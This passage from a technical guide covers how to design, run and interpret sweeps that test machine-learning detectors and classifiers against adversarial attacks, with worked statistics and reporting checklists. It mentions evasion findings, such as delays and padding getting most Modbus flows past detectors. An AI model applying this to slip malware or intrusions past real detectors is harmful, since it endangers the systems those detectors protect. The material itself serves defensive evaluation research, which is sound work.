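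A larger study supports the criticism of word-swapping attacks. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people and concluded that existing attacks are impractical where people check the text. They also found that earlier, smaller studies had overestimated the attacks' success. Human suspicion matters less if only a program reads the text, but the text must still serve the attacker's purpose.

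### Images whose label has changed

An attacker who controls an image file can usually change each pixel independently, so almost every point within the budget is an image they could produce. However, some permitted changes may also change the correct label. In a test of robust accuracy, answers are scored against the original label, so if a change turns a 3 into something that people read as an 8, "8" counts as wrong and "3" as correct.

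In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits, within the budgets used to test defences, until people gave some of them a different label. Robust classifiers often kept the original label, which was now wrong. Some of these classifiers came with a proof that no change within the budget could alter their output, which guaranteed that they would misclassify these images. The researchers also found that defences against ordinary attacks made this kind of error worse.

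The result also shows why distances between images in a dataset aren't enough to choose a budget. The distances that Risse and colleagues measured make a budget of 0.3 look safe for handwritten digits, but an altered digit's label changes if it looks like a different digit to a person, even if it doesn't match another image in the dataset.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their best network was about 74% accurate under AutoAttack. They showed people the attacked images that had fooled it and estimated that human accuracy under this attack would also level off near 90%. They attribute the limit to altered images that no longer match their original labels.

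If the estimate is right, a strong attack at this budget changes the correct label of about one image in ten, contrary to the usual assumption that the label stays the same. A sensible target for robust accuracy is then about 90%, which leaves the network 16 points short instead of 26. The human study was small, so the 90% is only approximate. It also may not apply to attacks on weaker models. An undefended network usually gives a wrong answer after a much smaller change, so the attack is less likely to alter what the image shows.

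### Are feature-space sweeps still worth running?

Mutua and colleagues argue that attacks with unrealistic changes can lead defenders to spend money on hypothetical problems. They also worry that the large number of papers on these attacks makes every machine-learning detector seem unreliable. But they accept that researchers need to know how detectors respond to all kinds of attack in order to build better detectors.

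The main argument for feature-space sweeps is that they can put an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. If the budget includes every change an attacker can really make, and no change within it gets an input past the detector, then no real change will either. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* states this as a theorem: a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the limits that the real constraints impose. The reverse doesn't hold, because the successful feature vector may not correspond to any object.

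A high detection rate in a feature-space sweep therefore doesn't need to be confirmed with real packets or apps, if the search was exact or close to it and the budget covers everything the attacker can do. When the detection rate is low, the critics are right that the sweep has only shown that a threat is possible. Confirming the threat requires building altered objects and checking that they work. The size of the error varies considerably. The stricter rules for text removed most of the attacks' success, but recalculating linked features hardly changed Zaro's results.

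Critics less often mention that feature-space sweeps can also understate the threat, because a small ε can exclude changes that are easy to make. Zaro's two tree ensembles stayed robust at a budget of 0.5 standard deviations per feature. In the Modbus study, simple delays and padding got most flows past similar models, without any search or knowledge of the features. The datasets and detectors differ, so this isn't a direct comparison. But Modbus traffic is so regular that a short delay may be many standard deviations long, far outside a budget of 0.5.

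Speed is the other reason to start in feature space. In the Android study, choosing which features to add took almost no time, while editing the apps made up most of the work, and running all the configurations took about a month. A sensible compromise is to search in feature space first and build real objects only for the inputs that might be vulnerable. This saves little work if the search finds a possible evasion for nearly every input, as it would have for Drebin.

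Vitorino and colleagues claim that training a detector on unrealistic examples only makes it worse on real traffic. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this idea on text classifiers, botnet detectors and malware detectors in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Training on unrealistic examples sometimes protected against realistic attacks as well as training on realistic ones did, and sometimes helped only a little.

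## How should a sweep be designed and read?

A sweep is a planned set of runs that vary an attack's settings over stated ranges. Its design depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. To choose between two detectors, the evaluator needs both robustness curves over the budgets that a real attacker could use. To find the budget at which one detector fails, the evaluator needs closely spaced budgets where its robustness curve falls. To find out whether an attacker has to tune the attack carefully, the evaluator also needs to vary the search settings.

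### State the threat

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities before testing, because otherwise no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. For a detector, the goal is usually to get malicious inputs labelled benign, so the sweep should alter only malicious inputs. The capabilities are the budget and the realistic limits from the previous section.

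The safest assumption is that the attacker knows how the defence works. As in cryptography, the defender can still keep a secret if it's easy to replace and queries can't reveal it. A fixed random vector added to a network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

An attacker without access to the model still knows something about it. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector based on what a program does when it runs. Adding code that never runs can't affect this detector, so an attacker has to know at least what kind of features it uses.

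A sweep can also vary the attacker's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of the detector's features that the attacker knew. Against one neural detector, their attack succeeded 55% of the time when the attacker knew 10% of the features and 98% of the time when the attacker knew 80%.

### Choose the ranges and the spacing

Budgets spaced by roughly equal ratios work better than equal steps until the evaluator knows where detection falls. The values 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 cover a fifty-fold range in six runs. The network that Merzouk and colleagues attacked had already failed at 0.03, so a sweep that started at 0.1 would have missed the whole fall.

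A second round can then add budgets where detection changes most. Detection by Zaro's 1D-CNN fell from 91% to 19% between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. A run at about 0.32 would show which part of that interval contains most of the fall, and one more run inside that part would narrow the range to budgets that differ by a factor of about 1.26.

When a sweep varies the share of features an attack may change, it's better to choose whole numbers of features and convert them to percentages afterwards. On a detector with 41 features, limits of 5%, 6% and 7% all allow two changed features, so the sweep would test the same setting three times.

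### Run the controls

Three extra budgets test the experiment itself:

- **Zero.** The evaluator runs the full attack code with every change set to zero. Detection has to match the rate on the unaltered inputs. Any difference comes from the processing, such as a wrong scale or a rounding error, which may have happened in the Cardiff sweep.
- **Random noise.** *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests trying at least 10,000 random changes per input, or a few hundred thousand on about a hundred inputs. The search starts far from the input and, after each success, continues only at smaller distances. If it finds an evasion that the real attack missed, the attack needs improving.
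- **A very large budget.** With no limit at all, an attack should always succeed, because it can turn the input into an example of another class. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

When testing a detector with a very large perturbation budget, the evaluator should let the attack change every feature, because locked features can keep detection high at any budget. The attack could then turn a malicious flow into a copy of a benign flow that the detector accepts, so if the attack still fails, the problem is in its search.

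The evaluator can also run the sweep on a linear classifier as a control, comparing every cell with the exact answer from the earlier formula, ε ≥ f(x)/Sₖ. If a defence uses randomness, the evaluator can fix the random choice, check that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness.

### Tune the search at each budget

Search settings that work at one budget may be too weak at another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to the allowed change and inversely proportional to the step size. An attack tuned at ε = 0.05 may therefore stop too early at ε = 0.5, making detection there look better than it is.

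The evaluator should try different search settings at each budget on a separate set of inputs, then run the best few on the test inputs. A simple final check is to double the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the search hadn't finished. For image classifiers at a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks usually finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, but researchers have needed a million steps for some defences. A small step limit is hard to justify as part of the threat model, since few attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

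Tuning can't make an unsuitable attack effective. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), the saliency-map attack often failed on defended image classifiers, while a newer attack that limits the number of changed values succeeded almost every time, with some changes 10 to 100 times smaller. A sweep over θ and γ alone could therefore reflect the saliency-map attack's weakness more than the classifier's robustness.

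### Fix the threshold and the queries

The evaluator should set a detector's threshold once, on unaltered benign inputs, and use it in every cell. Resetting it for each budget would mix the effect of the attack with that of a stricter or looser detector. The benign sample also has to be large enough to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 benign inputs produce about ten false alarms, give or take three, so the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error is 0.1 percentage points.

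Every cell should have the same maximum number of queries, and that maximum should be large enough for the hardest search. With a limit of 40 queries, Zaro's query-based attack could finish its search when ten features were available but not when 42 were, so the classifier would look safer at the larger share than it is. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* plots success against the number of queries, which shows whether more queries would still help.

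### Repeat the runs and record what changed

A sweep uses random seeds in two places, and the evaluator should treat them differently. A new search seed is another attempt on the same detector, so an input counts as evaded if any attempt succeeds. A new training seed produces a different detector. The evaluator should report the average and the range across these detectors, because an attacker faces only one of them. Zaro's five versions of the 1D-CNN detected between 7.1% and 31.5% of flows at ε = 0.5, so a single training run could have given a very different impression.

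For each input in each cell, the evaluator should save the detector's score, whether the input evaded detection, how many features changed, the largest change and the number of queries used. These records take little space, and most of the later analysis depends on them.

### What each design costs

Suppose an evaluator wants to test nine perturbation sizes per feature and nine fractions of features changed. With 200 malicious inputs and five trained versions of the detector, each combination of size and fraction requires 1,000 attacks.

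| Design | Attacks per input and detector | Attacks in total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 81 | 81,000 | Grows very fast with more settings |
| 40 random combinations | 40 | 40,000 | Can miss a small weak area |
| Binary search for the amount, at each share | at most 36 | at most 36,000 | Relies on a search that doesn't get worse at larger budgets |
| One setting at a time | 17 | 17,000 | Never combines two changes |
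| Minimum-norm attack, at each share | 9 | 9,000 | Needs an attack that can respect both limits |

At 1,000 queries per attack, the full grid takes 81 million queries and the minimum-norm design takes 9 million.

A binary search can produce a curve from an attack with a fixed budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used one to find the smallest successful ε for each input. With nine possible values of ε, the evaluator tests the middle one, then moves down after a success and up after a failure, which takes at most four attacks. If the attack succeeds at ε = 0.1 but fails at 0.3, a search that tests 0.3 first would then try only larger values and miss the evasion at 0.1. The evaluator also wouldn't see the rise in detection that a full grid would show.

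For the saliency-map attack, nine runs at the largest γ are enough, one for each θ, because each run also covers every smaller γ.

Full grids become impractical when search settings are included. Adding three search settings with four values each would increase the grid from 81 cells to 5,184, which would require about 5.2 million attacks. A random design could instead test 200 combinations with 200,000 attacks, and would have an 87% chance of including at least one of the most damaging 1% of combinations.

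A sensible approach is to sample the search settings at random on the tuning inputs, then run a small grid over the two budget limits. A minimum-norm attack can fill in the curve between the grid values.

### Why varying one setting at a time fails

The table shows invented detection rates for a small grid. The columns give the maximum share of features that the attack may change.

| Amount per feature (ε) | 5% of features | 20% of features | 50% of features |
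|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 60% | 20% |

From the top left cell, raising only the amount lowers detection from 99% to 96%, and raising only the share has the same effect. If the two losses simply added together, detection would still be 93% with both settings at their highest, but it is 20%.

The answer also depends on the starting point. From the middle cell, raising the amount subtracts 30 points and raising the share subtracts 20, so an evaluator would predict 40% for the strongest attack. From the bottom right cell, lowering either setting adds 76 points, so both settings look decisive.

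Varying one input at a time is common in many fields. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers that analysed how a model's output depends on its inputs, and about a third used this method. It is adequate for a linear model, where a given change in an input always has the same effect, but only 7% of the models were clearly linear.

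Saltelli and colleagues' *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* uses geometry to show how a sweep that varies one setting at a time can leave most combinations untested. If the range of each setting is one side of a cube, a sweep of this kind that starts from the centre can reach the faces but never the corners. Every tested point lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills about half of a three-dimensional cube, 8% of a six-dimensional one and 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one.

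These volumes shouldn't be taken too literally, since any finite set of runs leaves almost all of the space untested. More importantly, the runs never combine two changes, so they miss the corners of the space, where the most damaging attacks often are.

Varying one setting at a time is still useful. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) includes it among methods for initial screening, because a plot over a setting's full range can reveal thresholds and other nonlinear effects. In a sweep, it takes little compute and shows how many steps a search needs before its results level off. It also makes a surprising result easy to trace, because only one setting has changed.

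### How much of the variation comes from each setting

A method called functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, measures the combined effect. It writes the detection rate f at amount a and share s as

f(a, s) = f₀ + f_a(a) + f_s(s) + f_as(a, s)

Here f₀ is the average of all the cells, which is 80.8% in the invented grid. The term f_a is the difference between a row's average and f₀, and f_s is the same for a column. Whatever remains is the interaction, f_as. For the strongest attack, the bottom row's average of 58.7% gives f_a = −22.1, and the last column's average of 62.0% gives f_s = −18.8. The full calculation is

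20 = 80.8 − 22.1 − 18.8 − 19.9

so the interaction accounts for the last 19.9 points.

The variance of the nine cells is the average squared difference from f₀. It splits in the same way:

| Source | Variance | Proportion of total |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per feature | 267 | 42% |
| Share of changed features | 214 | 34% |
| Interaction | 154 | 24% |
| Total | 635 | 100% |

These proportions are known as Sobol indices. The index for one setting alone, the first-order index, is

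S_a = Var(average of f at each a) / Var(f)

Saltelli and colleagues explain it as the expected fractional reduction in variance if the evaluator could fix that setting. In the grid, fixing the amount would remove 42% of the variance on average, but the remaining variance depends heavily on the value chosen. With the amount fixed at 0.05, detection hardly varies with the share, and the remaining variance is only 1.6. At 0.3, the remaining variance is 964, more than the variance of the whole grid.

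A setting's total index also includes every interaction that involves the setting. It is 66% for the amount and 58% for the share. These add up to more than 100% because both include the same interaction. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), a setting's first-order and total indices are equal only if its effect adds to the effect of everything else. The gap between them therefore measures interaction. With three or more settings, the total index doesn't show which settings interact, according to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025).

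An evaluator who has run a full grid can calculate all of this without running more attacks. Otherwise, variance-based methods generally need many runs, and *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) warns that they can become impractical for large problems. One solution is to fit a fast approximate model to the available runs and calculate the indices from that model.

These proportions depend on the ranges tested. If the evaluator leaves out the bottom row, so that the amount goes up only to 0.1, the amount accounts for 33% of the variance, the share of changed features for 41% and the interaction for 27%. The share now appears to matter more, although the detector and the attack haven't changed. The calculation also weights each row equally, even though the three amounts are unevenly spaced.

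The scale used to measure detection also affects the size of the interaction. Detection can't exceed 100%, so a setting may have little room to lower it in one part of the grid and a lot in another. Converting each detection rate p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, can reduce this effect. The interaction then falls from 24% to 8% of the variance. The strongest attack still does much more damage than the sum of the two separate effects, but a large part of the interaction comes from measuring detection as a percentage.

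A large index also doesn't mean that a setting is dangerous. Variance measures how much the results differ, while a defender usually cares about the lowest result. This difference matters most for search settings, such as the step size and the number of steps. A real attacker would try to pick good values for these, so the evaluator should take the attacker's best result over them. Averaging over bad choices would make the detector look safer than it is.

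### Reading a heat map

A heat map shows the grid as coloured cells, with one setting on each axis. The colour scale should run from 0% to 100% on every map. Software often fits the scale to the data, which can make a fall from 99% to 96% look as large as a fall from 99% to 20%. Equal-sized cells also misrepresent how gradual a change is if the values on an axis are unevenly spaced.

Contours join points with the same detection rate and show how the two limits trade off. In the invented grid, detection is 90% when the attacker changes 20% of the features with an ε of 0.1. When the attacker changes 50% of the features, interpolation gives 90% detection at an ε of about 0.06. Changing 2.5 times as many features therefore lowers the ε that gives 90% detection by a factor of only 1.7. The uneven detector described earlier behaves similarly, because each additional feature has less effect than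 the previous ones. Where a contour runs parallel to an axis, changing the setting on that axis doesn't affect detection.

The grid also helps explain the large interaction. The amount multiplied by the share gives the largest total change the attack can make, and detection mostly falls as this product grows. From one corner of the grid to the opposite corner, one setting rises sixfold and the other tenfold, so the product rises sixtyfold.

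To find where detection collapses, the evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as a collapse, such as detection below 50%. By that threshold, detection in the last column collapses between an ε of 0.1 and 0.3. Reporting 0.3 as the breaking point would be wrong, since nobody tested the values in between. Detection in the other two columns never falls below 50%.

A flat region can have several causes, which the realised changes help to tell apart. Suppose detection is 70% whether the attack may change 50% or 80% of the features, and no attack changed more than 43%. The limit on the share of features isn't restricting the attack at either setting, so raising it makes no difference. If the attack stopped early on inputs that were still detected, the search may be stuck, so a different search is worth trying. If the failed attacks used everything that both limits allowed, the detector is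 more likely to be robust at those settings, although only an exact search could prove it.

If detection rises as the budget grows, the search has failed, as the saliency-map results showed. Chance can't explain the rise when the detector is deterministic and both cells use the same inputs. Even one input that evades the detector at the smaller budget but not at the larger one shows that the search at the larger budget missed a perturbation that works. If the two cells use different inputs or different trained detectors, a small rise could be due to chance.

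### Three ways to summarise the grid

Suppose an attack with a small step size evades a detector on half the inputs, and the same attack with a large step size evades it on the other half. Detection is 50% at each setting, so the average across settings and the result at the worst setting are both 50%. But every input evades the detector at one of the two settings, so detection is 0% if the evaluator takes the worst result for each input.

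| Summary | Result in the example | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average cell | 50% | Picks one of the tested settings at random |
| Worst cell | 50% | Has found the best single setting in advance and uses it for every input |
| Worst result for each input | 0% | Can try every setting on each input and use whichever works |

The average across cells rarely describes an attacker well, because it mixes attackers with very different budgets. In the invented grid of nine cells the average is 80.8%, and adding more cells with tiny budgets would raise it without making the detector any safer. Averaging over budgets makes sense only if the evaluator doesn't know which budget will apply but can say how likely each one is.

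The worst cell suits a transfer attack without feedback, such as one by the insider in the Cardiff study. In the invented grid, that cell is 20%.

Reporting the worst result for each input is appropriate when the attacker has white-box access or a private copy of the detector. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this summary when several attacks are available. The summary also avoids the unhelpful conclusion that defence A is better against attack X and defence B against attack Y. In the invented grid, the summary figure would be 20% or lower.

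Some attackers fall between the last two rows. If an attacker can send only three versions of each input before the defender blocks them, the evaluator can work out from the saved results for each input which three settings together let the most inputs through.

### How much could be chance?

With 200 inputs and a true detection rate of 50%, the standard error, or typical chance error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

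A 95% interval is therefore about 7 points either side of the measured rate.

Picking the lowest cell makes the problem worse. Suppose the true rate is 50% in all 81 cells of a grid, and each cell uses its own 200 inputs. On average, the lowest of the 81 independent results is about 2.4 standard errors, or 8.6 percentage points, below the true rate. The lowest cell would show about 41%, and the evaluator might recommend or warn about a setting that is no different from the other 80.

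Most sweeps use the same inputs in every cell. If the sample happens to contain many inputs that are easy to evade, detection falls in all the cells together, and the differences between cells are less affected by chance. If the correlation between any two cells is ρ, the expected shortfall of the lowest cell shrinks to

8.6 × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, that is about 3.8 points. But testing more settings on the same 200 inputs won't remove the error that all the cells share.

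Shared inputs also allow a paired test, which counts only the inputs on which two settings give different results. Suppose a detector catches 110 of 200 inputs under setting A and 96 under setting B. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference of 7 points has a standard error of 5 points and could easily be chance. But suppose 18 inputs are caught only under A and 4 only under B. If the settings were equally good, each of these 22 inputs would be equally likely to be caught under A or under B, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. A split of 60 and 46 could produce the same totals but would be little evidence of a difference.

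These calculations assume that the inputs are independent, but flows from the same attack session often aren't. If 200 flows come from 20 sessions, and all the flows in a session give the same result, the evaluator effectively has 20 observations and a standard error of 11 points. To get a confidence interval that accounts for this, the evaluator can resample whole sessions at random and recalculate the detection rate each time.

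The usual formula is also unreliable for rates near 0% and 100%. If a detector catches all 200 inputs, the formula gives a standard error of zero. A better conclusion is that the true detection rate is probably at least 98.5%, because a lower rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time.

The most reliable way to deal with the bias from picking the lowest of many results is to confirm the chosen setting on fresh inputs. The evaluator uses the sweep to find the worst cell, then runs that cell alone on, say, 1,000 new inputs. The new result doesn't have the selection bias, and its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points at a detection rate of 50%. This takes only 1,000 attacks for one trained detector, but it can't make up for a weak search.

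How to interpret the worst result for each input depends on whether the detector's outputs are fixed or random. If they are fixed, an evasion found on the 81st attempt is still real, and an attacker who could make the same attempts would find it too. If they are random and each attempt has a 2% chance of getting through by luck, 81 attempts will produce at least one apparent evasion for about 81% of the inputs. The evaluator should therefore repeat each apparent success many times and record how often it works.

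### What to report

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against following its own checklist mechanically, because a defence can meet every item and still be completely ineffective. The same applies to this list. In addition to the details needed for a single figure, the report on a sweep should include:

- the question that the sweep was meant to answer
- every combination tested and the detection rate for each, as numbers as well as colours. Zhang and colleagues say that they tested several budgets on a real network, but their table gives only one detection rate after each kind of attack, so a reader can't tell which budget produced it
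- the results with zero change, random noise, a very large budget and twice as many steps
- the search settings used at each budget, and the inputs used to tune them
- the threshold and the number of benign inputs used to set it
- the number of queries allowed and the number actually used
- the number of training seeds and search seeds, and how the evaluator combined their results
- the number of features changed and the size of the changes, separately for successful and failed attacks
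- whether the headline figure is the average cell, the worst cell or the worst result for each input, and which attacker it describes
- whether the cells share inputs, how uncertain the main figures are, and what happened on fresh data
- the code, the trained detectors and the result for each input. In one re-evaluation of published defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them
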